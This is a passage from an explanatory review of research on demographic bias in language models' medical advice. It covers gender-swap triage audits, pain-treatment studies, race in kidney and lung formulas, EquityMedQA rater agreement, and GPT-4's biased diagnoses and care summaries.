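Testing the direction of the flips works better, given enough cases. In simulations of a ten-point shift, McNemar's test detected it 94% of the time with 300 cases, 44% with 100 and less than 1% with 16. When the shift favoured one group in half the cases and the other group in the rest, the test detected it only 5% of the time, even with 300 cases. Researchers who suspect opposing effects have to run each version of each case several times or analyse each illness separately.

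### Gender swaps in emergency triage

The flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8% in *EQUITRIAGE* look alarming, but they count changes in both directions. The audit used 9,346 pairs of short cases based on real records from a Boston emergency department. The two versions in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name, and five models rated their urgency at temperature zero. The audit also reports how many flips went against women for each one that went against men, which allows a calculation of the net shift per 100 pairs:

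| Model | Flips | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Net shift against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0 | 8.2 | 3.8 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9 | 5.2 | 4.7 | +0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7 | 6.1 | 6.6 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8 | 21.0 | 22.8 | −1.8 |

Nemotron's rating changed almost four times as often as DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek had the larger net shift. For GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral, the imbalance could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where 91 rating changes disadvantaged women and 10 disadvantaged men.

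The number of random flips is harder to determine. The researchers treated any rate above 5% as more than chance. To check this, they ran 500 cases twice through Gemini, and only 2 of the 499 usable pairs showed a flip. But they ran this test on a different company's servers from the main audit and did not repeat it for the other four models.

*EQUITRIAGE* also included a "blind" condition, which gives a rough idea of the floor in the other models. The researchers removed the name, age and gender and made the pronouns neutral, so the two versions of a case should have been identical. The ratings still differed in 0.5% of pairs for Gemini, 4.8% for GPT-4.1 Nano, 11.9% for DeepSeek, 13.5% for Mistral and 63.5% for Nemotron. These floors are only approximate for the main test, because removing a patient's age may make a case harder to judge. But they suggest that many or most of the flips in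 DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron had nothing to do with gender. The audit's conclusion that all five models are systematically sensitive to gender is therefore too strong.

The direction of the flips can show a bias that the overall flip rate misses. DeepSeek's flip rate was practically the same with gender in the prompt (12.0%) and without it (11.9%). But with gender in the prompt, flips went against women 2.15 times as often as against men, and without it the ratio was 1.00. Random flips would be expected to go against women and men about equally often, so the imbalance is good evidence of bias.

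### Pain treatment in 17 models

Young and Matthews, who also conducted the triage audit, measured the floor for every model in their November 2026 research on pain, which consists of two studies. Both studies compared White men with seven other groups of patients (White women, and Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women). The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name.

Where possible, each pair of patients was run with the same seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices, to reduce chance differences within the pair. When the patient's stated identity changed but the seed stayed the same, Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 5.7% of pairs. When both changed, the figure was 19.3%, close to the 17.9% found when only the seed changed. Two models did not accept a seed, and pairing the seeds made little or no difference for half of the setups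 that did.

The first study tested four small models that anyone can download on six cases of acute pain, such as a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the models copied it every time. A copied rating can't reveal bias, so the researchers replaced the patient's rating with a description of the patient's behaviour, such as pacing or grimacing.

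No difference between groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study also ruled out differences of one point or more in pain ratings, but it could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points for strong opioids. Some models could therefore be giving strong opioids to 50% of White men and only 30% of another group. Each comparison used 30 or 60 pairs, but all of them came from the same six cases, which provide little evidence about pain patients in general.

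The second study tested 17 models in 24 configurations (combinations of a model and its settings). The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. The researchers added 50 cases from Q-Pain to the six cases, but ran the added ones on only 17 of the configurations. Q-Pain is a public set that a clinician wrote to test for bias. The models gave 58,080 responses.

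Of 1,386 comparisons between a group and White men, none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests across the whole study. Even before correction, only 25 met the usual 5% threshold, while chance could produce about 69 false positives if identity had no effect. But nearly half of the comparisons used only the six original cases and had almost no chance of remaining significant after correction. Even if all six cases differed in the same direction, chance alone would produce that result 2 times in 64, or 3% of the time, which is far too often when there are so many tests. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the 50 Q-Pain cases.

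On those cases, the evidence for equal pain ratings is strong. In 237 of 238 comparisons, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids is weaker:

| Q-Pain decision | Gap over 10 points ruled out | Gap over 5 points ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an opioid | 229 of 238 comparisons | 170 of 238 |
| Give the high dose | 222 of 238 comparisons | 118 of 238 |

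Six differences were significant under a less strict correction applied within each model. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered Black men an opioid about ten percentage points more often than White men. Young and Matthews suggest that training may make models more cautious when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this.

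Answers differed far more between models than between patients. When the patient in the Q-Pain cases was a White man, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. Gemma's 6% came from a compressed copy on a local computer. A less compressed copy from an online service recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often, although the software and prompt format also differed. A hospital therefore can't assume that a reassuring audit of one copy applies to another.

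The research has other limits:

- **The task was narrow.** Each model received one short English prompt and returned a few fixed fields and a sentence of explanation. Real records are longer and may reveal a patient's background through dialect, address or insurance.
- **The right answer never varied.** In all 50 Q-Pain cases, the clinician's answer was to offer an opioid at the low dose, so the cases cannot show whether models wrongly give opioids to some groups.
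- **Some models had little room to differ.** Nine of the 17 configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered other patients more.
- **The cases may be unrepresentative or familiar.** A language model helped to draft the six original cases and no clinician reviewed them, while Q-Pain has been public since 2021 and may be in the models' training data.
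- **The analysis was exploratory.** The researchers wrote their hypotheses in final form after seeing the first study's results.

### Why the two audits do not conflict

The triage audit's flip rates count every changed answer, whereas the pain research tested for a consistent difference between groups. In the pain research, with reasoning switched on and race stated, GLM-4.6 changed its pain rating in 42% of Q-Pain comparisons when the patient's identity changed, and in 41% when the identical prompt was run again. A model can therefore have a flip rate as high as Nemotron's without its answers being consistently worse for any group.

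DeepSeek-V3.1 still shows a bias against women in triage that is a net shift and not just noise. The pain research tested a later DeepSeek model on a different task, and a model may underestimate how urgent a woman's chest pain is without giving her a lower dose of painkiller. The triage audit could also detect smaller shifts because it had 9,346 pairs. With 50 cases, the pain research could not have reliably detected a shift of 4.4 percentage points in high-dose decisions in most of the models.

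### Names, labels and rankings

A single name can produce a false finding. In the six-case study, which used two names for each group, Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's when the prompt gave only names. Almost all of the difference came from one White man's name, "Greg Baker", which had an average rating of 7.67, compared with 7.73 to 7.83 for the other 15 names. The second White man's name, "Todd Walsh", averaged 7.77. If the study had used only "Greg Baker" for White men, it might have reported a bias against them. The gap is tiny, and the researchers did not test it formally. Names also suggest a person's age, class and region, so one name represents a whole group poorly.

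The triage audit separated the effects of names and gender words for DeepSeek-V3.1. When only the gender word changed, flips went against women 1.57 times as often as against men. Flips had no clear direction (a ratio of 1.02) when a name was replaced with another from the same gender and racial group. The ratio was highest, at 2.15, when gender and name changed together. Changing only the word "man" to "woman" would have revealed the bias but underestimated it.

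The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions* (2026), by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues and cited by Young and Matthews, used 14.8 million prompts to compare ways of signalling the same group. The cues had only partly overlapping effects on the models' responses, so the apparent size of a bias, and even which group it favoured, depended on the cue. A study that states a patient's race may therefore produce different results from one that uses names, even if both are sound.

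The format of the question also matters. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran tested hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 preplanned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But whether the model rated people one by one or ranked them against each other had effects about as large as the apparent demographic effects.

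A model can show no gap between groups when it rates patients but a large one when it ranks them. Suppose it gives equally ill patients an urgency rating of 3 out of 5 whether they are named Greg or Jamal. When it must choose which of the two goes first, it picks Greg in 70 of 100 pairs and Jamal in 30, a gap of 40 percentage points. The ratings are the better guide to what will happen to Jamal if nurses see equally rated patients in order of arrival, but the rankings are better if the model arranges the queue. The researcher would also have to list Jamal first in half of the pairs, because a model may tend to pick whichever patient is listed first.

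## When should a model treat groups of patients differently?

Patients sometimes need different answers to the same question. Suppose two women ask a chatbot whether they can take isotretinoin for severe acne, and one is pregnant. The drug can cause serious birth defects, so giving both women the same reassuring answer would be dangerous.

A justified difference is a difference in output between groups that sound medical evidence supports. There are three main grounds for one:

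- **Biology.** Age, sex and pregnancy affect which diseases are likely and which drugs are safe. Ancestry can matter too. People whose ancestors lived where malaria was common more often have G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition that makes the malaria drug primaquine dangerous.
- **Prevalence produced by social conditions.** A group may have more lung disease because its members more often live near busy roads or work with dust.
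- **Circumstances.** A patient without insurance may need a cheaper drug, and one without a car may need a clinic on a bus route.

Biological differences between groups can change which treatment is right. A high rate of disease in a group can justify looking for the disease sooner, but asking a patient about her job would reveal more about her risk than her race does. A patient's circumstances affect how she can get care, but not how much she needs.

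### Age and urgent care

In July and August 2023, Andreadis, Newman and colleagues asked GPT-4 about 27 common complaints for *Mixed methods assessment of the influence of demographics on medical advice* (2024). They wrote 540 prompts from the patient's point of view, varying the patient's age, sex and race or ethnicity, and ran the set three times. GPT-4 recommended urgent care significantly more often to 75-year-olds than to 25-year-olds, but showed no significant difference by race or sex.

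In their review, Suenghataiphorn and colleagues list the age result as allocative harm. That label would be right only if the older patients did not need the extra urgency, and for some complaints they clearly do. According to *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, two standard scores for heart patients, TIMI and GRACE, give more points to people over 65.

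The result does not prove that GPT-4's advice was right either, because Andreadis and colleagues compared the model with WebMD's symptom checker, not with real patients' outcomes. A total across 27 complaints could also combine sensible caution about chest pain with needless caution about a runny nose.

A difference in risk justifies different advice only if it is large enough to change what the patient should do. Suppose a clinic sends anyone with at least a 2% chance of a heart attack to hospital, and three people report the same chest pain (the risks are invented):

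| Patient | Chance of a heart attack | Right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 0.2% | See a doctor this week |
| Man, 75 | 12% | Go to hospital now |
| Woman, 75 | 8% | Go to hospital now |

Age changes the advice here. Sex changes the risk, but the risk for both older patients is far above 2%, so a model would be wrong to send only the man to hospital.

### Sex and chest pain

Sex can still be relevant to what a model tells someone with chest pain. Nastasi, Courtright and colleagues (2023), in *A vignette-based evaluation of ChatGPT's ability*, recorded one reply that described how heart attacks can cause less typical symptoms in women. Telling a woman this could help her recognise an emergency.

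Other differences are harder to defend. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* tested ChatGPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in May 2023. It used 19 cases that earlier researchers had designed so that sex, race and income should not affect care. In one case, ChatGPT-4 suggested coronary artery disease (narrowed arteries in the heart) for White patients and Black men, but not for Black women or Hispanic patients. Bard suggested it for every group except Hispanic men.

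A real difference in risk between men and women can't explain a list that includes White women and leaves out Hispanic men. Chance might explain it, because the researchers kept only the first response to each version.

A difference in how a model treats two groups is not justified just because doctors treat them differently too. In *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, clinicians diagnosed a White man and a Black woman about equally accurately. But they recommended immediate referral to an emergency department, as the guidelines advise, in 22% of responses for the man and 14% for the woman. A model that copied them would repeat the gap and would also fail to refer most patients in both groups.

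### Race in kidney formulas

Doctors use a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product that muscles make, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. A lower estimate means worse kidney function, and 60 is a common cutoff. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which raised a result of 55 to about 64. One reason for such adjustments was an assumption that Black patients have more muscle.

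According to *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity*, the race adjustment in older kidney function formulas overestimated Black patients' kidney function and may have delayed their referrals and transplants. In 2021, American kidney specialists recommended a formula that doesn't use race.

Removing race from a kidney function formula affects some patient populations more than others. *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* reports that a race-neutral calculation reclassified one in three Black patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. But *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that the 2009 and 2021 formulas agreed on whether someone had chronic kidney disease for about 99% of the people studied in Amsterdam.

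Language models learned from text that contained the old formula. For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each, between May and August 2023. Two doctors checked every answer for discredited claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

All four models gave some race-based answers about kidney or lung function. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes used race to estimate kidney function even when the question did not mention it, and some answers included false claims about Black people's muscles as justification. All four also described differences in skin thickness between Black and White people that do not exist, but they correctly answered that there is no difference in brain size. Because the bad answers often appeared in only some of the five runs, a single run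 could have missed them.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured how much race changed the estimates. They invented 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races (Black or White), and asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 formula to the answers, which gave a multiplier for Black patients:

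| Source | Multiplier for Black patients | An estimate of 55 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 1.159 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 55.4 |
| 2021 formula | None | 55.0 |

GPT-4 almost reproduced the old adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro made almost no adjustment. GPT-4 and Claude's estimates were also too high overall, averaging 112 and 109, compared with 93 from the 2021 formula for the same invented patients, so they could miss kidney disease in people of any race.

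Newer models have replaced all three, and the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023. The results show that the problem persisted beyond the models Omiye and colleagues tested, but they don't show whether current models still have it. A hospital can avoid the question by using ordinary software to apply the 2021 formula.

### Race in lung formulas

A common lung test measures how much air a person can blow out in one second. Doctors compare the result with the amount they would expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The GLI-2012 formulas also used race and predicted lower values for Black people, so a low reading could be labeled normal. Their 2022 replacement, GLI-Global, uses the same formula for everyone, based on an average across four racial groups. American and European lung specialists now recommend it.

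Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, argue that the new formula still makes an assumption about race. If pollution, dangerous work and other social conditions caused the whole gap between Black and White people, the right healthy value for a Black patient would be the same as for a White one. If they caused none of it, the 2012 value for Black patients would be right. GLI-Global lies between the two:

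$$\text{implied social share} = \frac{\text{GLI-Global value} - \text{2012 value for Black patients}}{\text{2012 value for White patients} - \text{2012 value for Black patients}}$$

In US survey data, the share was 62%. An earlier study by Adibi and colleagues attributed only 26% of the gap to social conditions, though survey estimates can include only the conditions recorded. The 62% results from giving the four groups equal weight and was not chosen to match evidence about causes.

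The assumption affects individual results. Suppose the 2012 formulas expect 4.0 litres from a White man and 3.4 from a Black man of the same age and height, and the Black man blows out 3.0 litres:

| Assumed social share of the gap | Expected amount | His result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the 2012 formula) | 3.40 litres | 88% of expected |
| 26% | 3.56 litres | 84% |
| 62% (GLI-Global) | 3.77 litres | 80% |
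| 100% | 4.00 litres | 75% |

Without a race adjustment, a Black man's lung function is reported as a lower percentage of the predicted value. This might get him treated earlier, but it might also disqualify him from work as a firefighter. In 1978, a US safety rule for cotton workers required the adjustment to stop employers from turning away Black applicants. The adjustment can therefore protect job applicants but harm patients by delaying their treatment.

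Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that, except in special cases, it is mathematically impossible for scores to have the same average in each group and also mean the same risk for every patient who gets a given score. With race-averaged scores, Black and White patients with the same score have about the same risk of death, but Black people score lower on average. Race-specific scores remove the difference in averages, but a Black patient then has a higher risk than a White patient with the same score.

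It is also hard to show which formula is correct. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested how well lung scores predicted death within ten years among people with or at risk of lung disease. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the race-specific formula scored 0.60 and GLI-Global 0.64. A deliberately bad formula, which used the same expected amount of air for everyone regardless of age, sex or height, scored 0.79, probably because older people blow out less air and die sooner. Predicting death accurately is therefore weak evidence that a formula describes healthy lungs correctly.

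The 2023 chatbots' answers about lung capacity included race only when the question mentioned it. GPT-4, for example, gave normal values as 10–15% lower for Black people. Han and colleagues found that racial adjustments also persisted in the lung estimates of the models they tested.

### The same advice for a cholesterol test and a heart attack

In February 2023, Nastasi and colleagues put 96 questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The questions came from invented patients who wanted advice about a cholesterol test, chest pain or care for severe heart failure, and who said they had either good insurance or none. Of the replies, 37 took insurance into account, often by suggesting cheaper places to get care, such as community health centres.

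Referring an uninsured man to a community clinic for a routine cholesterol test is considerate, because he gets the test and avoids a large bill. If the same man has crushing pain on the left side of his chest, sending him to the clinic could be fatal. ChatGPT came close to this mistake when it told one uninsured 25-year-old to go to either a community clinic or an emergency department. When the same patient had good insurance, it recommended only the emergency department.

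The researchers did not repeat the questions, so this single reply may have been due to chance, but it is a useful example of how to judge such advice. Advice about where to get care and how to pay for it can depend on a patient's income, as long as the patient still gets the care the illness requires. If the best treatment is too expensive, the model should name it before offering a cheaper one. Otherwise the patient won't know to ask a charity, a hospital or family for help paying for the better one.

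### How EquityMedQA judges different answers

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, built EquityMedQA, a collection of questions designed to provoke biased answers. They worked mainly at Google and tested the company's medical model, Med-PaLM 2. The collection has seven datasets:

| Dataset | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| OMAQ | 182 questions | Openly or subtly biased questions, often badly worded |
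| EHAI | 300 questions | Well-meant questions related to US health inequalities |
| FBRT-Manual | 150 questions | Questions people wrote after studying Med-PaLM 2's failures |
| FBRT-LLM | 3,558 questions | Variations that Med-PaLM 2 generated |
| TRINDS | 106 questions | Tropical and infectious diseases |
| CC-Manual | 123 pairs | Pairs people wrote that differ in identity or context |
| CC-LLM | 200 pairs | Similar pairs that Med-PaLM 2 generated |

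Raters looked for six types of bias:

- inaccuracy for some groups
- leaving out some groups' experiences
- stereotyping
- ignoring social causes of inequality
- accepting a biased premise in the question
- potentially withholding care, resources or information from some groups

Under this scheme, a model can fail by ignoring a patient's identity. In one EHAI question, a person from a low-income family is coughing up blood and asks how to get lung cancer screening without insurance. A good answer would explain the affordable options and say that coughing up blood needs a prompt examination, because screening is for people without symptoms.

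For the pairs, raters answered three questions:

1. Should the ideal answers differ?
2. How do the model's actual answers differ?
3. Do the two answers, taken together, show bias?

Asking first whether the ideal answers would differ allows for justified differences. In one pair, a White woman and a Black man each ask about their risk factors for breast cancer, and good answers should differ because the disease is much rarer in men. Other pairs are less clear, such as a "middle eastern patient" and a "mixed-race elderly non-binary patient" who both have heart failure and ask about a transplant. Age may matter to that decision, but the patients also differ in ethnicity and gender, so a rater cannot tell which detail caused a difference in the answers.

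Physicians reported bias in 12.7% of their ratings of the CC-Manual pairs, and health equity experts in 18.3%. When raters thought the ideal answers should be the same, they reported more bias if the content of the actual answers differed, but there was no clear relationship between content differences and reported bias when they thought the ideal answers should differ. The method is therefore better at detecting unjustified differences than failures to adapt.

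### How far the raters agreed

On a separate set of 240 questions, at least three people in each group judged nearly every answer. The groups were physicians, health equity experts and consumers (members of the public without medical training). Pfohl and colleagues measured agreement within each group in two ways, and on both scales 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Group | Ratings that reported bias | Answers a majority called biased | Randolph's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
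|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 1.7% | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Health equity experts | 22% | 8.0% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Consumers | 43% | 21.0% | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The two measures differ so much because they calculate chance agreement differently. Suppose two raters each label one answer in ten as biased, at random. They agree 82% of the time, almost always because both say "no bias". With two options, Randolph's kappa assumes 50% agreement by chance, so its value is 0.64. Krippendorff's alpha adjusts for how rarely the raters report bias, so its value is about zero. The physicians' high kappa therefore mostly reflects how seldom they reported bias, and no group agreed much about *which* answers were biased.

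Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 or over.

Raters also disagreed about whether the ideal answers to a CC-Manual pair should differ. Alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.28 among physicians and −0.07 among equity experts, the latter no better than chance. A study that relies on one rater to decide whether a difference is justified may mostly measure that person's opinion.

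Agreement among raters would not guarantee accuracy either. Pfohl and colleagues gave Med-PaLM 2 the nine questions from Omiye and colleagues, and five physicians and five equity experts judged each answer. When asked how to estimate kidney function, the model gave an inaccurate formula that multiplied the result by 1.21 for Black patients. Most raters did not report bias in the answers that recommended race-based kidney formulas. Only one rater in each group objected to a false claim about skin thickness.

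### Hide identity or use it?

Some people think a model should not be given a patient's demographic identity unless there is a proven need. Mass General Brigham takes this view of race, which it calls a social construct and an unreliable guide to genetic difference. The best argument for this view is that doctors can often directly measure what they need to know. A blood test can detect G6PD deficiency, and measuring cystatin C, a substance in the blood, can improve an estimate of kidney function without using race. Racial categories also fit many people badly. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries in which 22% to 43% did not see themselves in the categories that existing formulas use. And a model that has a patient's race as an input may give it more weight than any evidence supports, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

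Others think a model should use identity wherever evidence supports it. Their best argument is that hiding a patient's identity can harm the people this is meant to protect. One EquityMedQA question describes a Black patient in intensive care who is increasingly short of breath while a skin monitor keeps showing a healthy oxygen level of 98%. These monitors can overestimate oxygen in people with dark skin, so a model that doesn't know the patient is Black might trust the reading. Two medical societies have kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures because removing it would have made the calculators disproportionately less accurate, which the societies considered unfair to underserved groups.

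In cancer treatment, it can be hard to tell whether it is safer to include race when estimating kidney function or to leave it out. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients and ten cancer drugs. Removing race from the 2009 kidney formula increased the number of patients who would have been ineligible for a drug or needed a dose adjustment by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The change protects patients from toxic doses if the lower kidney estimates are correct, but denies them effective treatment if the estimates are too low.

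Many patients seem comfortable with the use of race in medical calculators, though a survey cannot show whether those calculators are accurate. In the 43-country survey, 75% accepted race as an input, and 88% did if their doctor explained why. Only 47% accepted postcodes, so replacing race with a measure of neighbourhood poverty might not increase trust.

The case for hiding a patient's race from a model is much stronger than the case for hiding age, sex or pregnancy, which affect the right answer to many ordinary medical questions. A model should probably use race only where there is a specific, tested reason, such as the lower accuracy of oxygen monitors on darker skin. Whether to hide income may depend on the task. A model could judge how urgently a man with chest pain needs care without knowing whether he has insurance, and be given that information only when helping him find a way to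 pay.

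## Can one answer cause more than one of these harms?

One answer can cause all three harms at once. *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) provides the best example, testing a single model on four medical tasks. Newer models have replaced the GPT-4 of 2023, but the results still show how the harms can occur together or separately.

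### Four tests of GPT-4

In the first test, which concerned teaching material, the researchers asked GPT-4 to invent 1,000 patients with each of 18 diseases. Docking and colleagues later repeated this method with newer models. One of the diseases was sarcoidosis, which causes clusters of inflamed tissue, often in the lungs, and is more common in Black people and in women. GPT-4 exaggerated both patterns. Of its 1,000 sarcoidosis patients, 966 were Black, and 810 were Black women. Telling GPT-4 to consider how common each disease is in each group changed little. Telling it to avoid bias produced too many women and too many Black patients, regardless of how common the disease is in those groups. These results are relevant to representational harm because they show which people GPT-4 depicts as having a disease.

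The second test, on diagnosis, used 19 cases from NEJM Healer, a training tool in which experts had listed the likely diagnoses. Zack and colleagues chose cases in which race and gender should not change that list. They wrote eight versions of each case, covering four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and ran each version through GPT-4 25 times. In seven of the 19 cases, the patient's race or gender significantly changed how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis, which is evidence of a performance disparity. No group had worse results in every case, so an average across all 19 could have hidden the differences.

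The third test covered care plans, which are relevant to allocative harm. In the same 19 cases, GPT-4 recommended a CT scan, MRI or abdominal ultrasound in 34% of its answers about Black patients and 43% of those about White patients. (The researchers describe this difference of nine percentage points as 9% less often.) Its referrals to specialists did not differ significantly by race.

GPT-4 also rated tests for a heart case that other researchers had given to cardiologists. It rated a stress test, which monitors the heart during exertion, as highly important in 115 of 200 answers about a woman (58%) and 141 of 200 about an otherwise identical man (71%). The cardiologists showed no significant gender difference on the stress test, but they favoured men for angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. GPT-4 also favoured men for angiography, but only slightly, with average ratings of 5.29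 out of 10 for men and 5.02 for women.

Like the income gap in Omar's study, these gaps do not show which patients got the wrong advice, because Zack and colleagues had no correct rate of scans or stress tests for comparison.

In the fourth test, GPT-4 judged patients in eight cases that researchers had written to look for bias in nurses. It rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Its average rating for the statement that a patient was exaggerating their pain was 3.84 for White men, 2.76 for Black men and 2.24 for Black women. This reverses the familiar pattern in which doctors doubt Black patients' pain.

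Other ratings followed more familiar stereotypes. GPT-4's average agreement that a patient was abusing Percocet, an opioid painkiller, was 2.80 for Black men, compared with 2.20 for Black women and 2.36 for White women. GPT-4 also agreed more strongly that a family was hiding a patient's alcohol abuse when the patient was a Hispanic woman than when she was an Asian woman. Only five of the 22 statements produced any significant differences.

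The ratings of White men fit Rauh and colleagues' definition of representational harm, which covers any unfair portrayal of someone on the basis of identity. They fit Crawford's definition less well, because she was describing systems that reinforce a group's subordination.

### A wrong diagnosis for a sore throat

One of the 19 cases described a sexually active teenager with a sore throat. The correct diagnosis was infectious mononucleosis, a viral illness also called glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked it first for every White patient, male or female, but not for every man in the other groups:

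| Patient | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Accuracy gap with White men |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 100% | None |
| Black men | 42 of 50 (84%) | 16 points |
| Hispanic men | 32 of 50 (64%) | 36 points |
| Asian men | 32 of 50 (64%) | 36 points |

In the remaining answers, GPT-4 put gonorrhoea of the throat first.

The table shows a performance disparity, since the symptoms and the correct answer were the same for everyone. The mistake is also a stereotype, because gonorrhoea is a stigmatised infection and GPT-4 ranked two others, HIV and syphilis, higher for Black, Hispanic and Asian men than for White men. The stereotype is a distributional harm because gonorrhoea is a reasonable possibility for any sexually active patient with a sore throat, so no single answer looks prejudiced.

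The third harm is possible but wasn't observed, because Zack and colleagues report how GPT-4 ranked the diagnoses in this case, not what treatment would have followed. A doctor who trusted the ranking might prescribe antibiotics, which do nothing for a virus, and tell the patient to warn his partners about an infection he doesn't have. The doctor might also fail to tell him to avoid contact sports, which can be dangerous because mononucleosis can enlarge the spleen. But mononucleosis stayed near the top of GPT-4's list, with an average rank of 1.1 across all patients, so a doctor who tested for both illnesses would soon find the right one.

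The results don't fit the explanation that GPT-4 was using real differences in how common gonorrhoea is. In the United States, reported rates are much higher among Black people than among Asian people, yet GPT-4 made the mistake more than twice as often for Asian men. Zack and colleagues also found that, across the 19 cases, GPT-4 did not consistently rank the correct disease higher for the groups in which it is more common.

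These harms can occur separately. In another case, the patient was short of breath because of a blood clot in the lungs. GPT-4 listed the clot first for both men and women, but it ranked panic and anxiety higher for women (an average rank of 7.5, compared with 8.6 for men), so its answers contained a stereotype even though the first diagnosis was correct. If GPT-4 had instead put a bacterial throat infection first for the Hispanic men, its answers would have been just as inaccurate but much less insulting.

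A stereotype can make a model more accurate for the group it stereotypes. If the teenager had had gonorrhoea, the same tendency would have made GPT-4 more likely to find it in Hispanic and Asian men and to miss it in White men. This may partly explain why Zack and colleagues found stereotypes in GPT-4's answers but no group for which it consistently performed worst.

### From a vague summary to less care

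One harm can also cause another, as when a biased description leads to worse care. Sam Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) examined a setting where this could easily happen. English councils provide social care to older people according to need, and the staff who make these decisions may rely on a summary because a full record can span decades.

Rickman took notes on 617 people in London, with an average age of 82, and made a male and a female version of each. Four models then wrote 29,616 summaries. Gemma, whose blunter descriptions of men came up earlier, produced pairs such as these:

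| Gemma's summary of the man | Gemma's summary of the woman |
|---|---|
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "currently underweight" | "ongoing issues with inadequate food intake" |
| "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "independent and able to maintain her personal care" |

These summaries can also fit all three categories. They cause the representational harm discussed earlier, and they show a performance disparity because the summaries of women are less complete. If a care manager gives a woman fewer hours of help as a result, that is an allocative harm.

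The examples show larger differences than the average. Across all of Gemma's summaries, words about physical health were about 5% more common for men, and words about mental health about 8% more common. The differences came mainly from leaving out women's problems rather than inventing men's. Rickman checked the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 instances of a model adding a condition that was not in the notes.

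Rickman did not show the summaries to care managers or measure what help anyone received, so it is an assumption that the summaries would affect care. Staff assess people in person, which Rickman thinks would correct some of the false impression but not all. According to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care*, it is unclear which models councils use. Google responded that Gemma had since reached its third generation, as Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* reports.

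Researchers could easily test this step by giving half of a group of care managers the male summary and the other half the female one, then asking how many hours of help the person needs each week.

### From a stigmatising note to a treatment decision

The evidence is better for a similar step in which the reader is another model. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, described earlier, nine models chose less intensive treatment after reading notes with stigmatising language. Each model picked one of four plans, which the researchers scored 0, 50, 50 or 100. For a man with sickle cell pain, the lowest-scoring plan was an injection of ketorolac, an anti-inflammatory drug, and the highest-scoring was a large dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid.

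Because the researchers controlled the wording, they could show that it caused the change in treatment. But some of the stigmatising sentences also changed the facts. In the oxycodone pair quoted earlier, for example, the wording changes from "sometimes" to "frequently". Another pair contrasts "poor effort" during a joint examination with movement that is "limited by discomfort". A careful doctor might also treat these patients differently. A higher score doesn't always mean better care, since a patient may not need the largest dose or an operation.

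The patient's name, age, race and gender had far less effect than the wording. An audit that changed only the patient's identity could miss the effect of stigmatising wording. Such wording creates a gap between groups only if some groups' notes contain more of it. Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which doctors' notes about some minority groups were more negative in tone.

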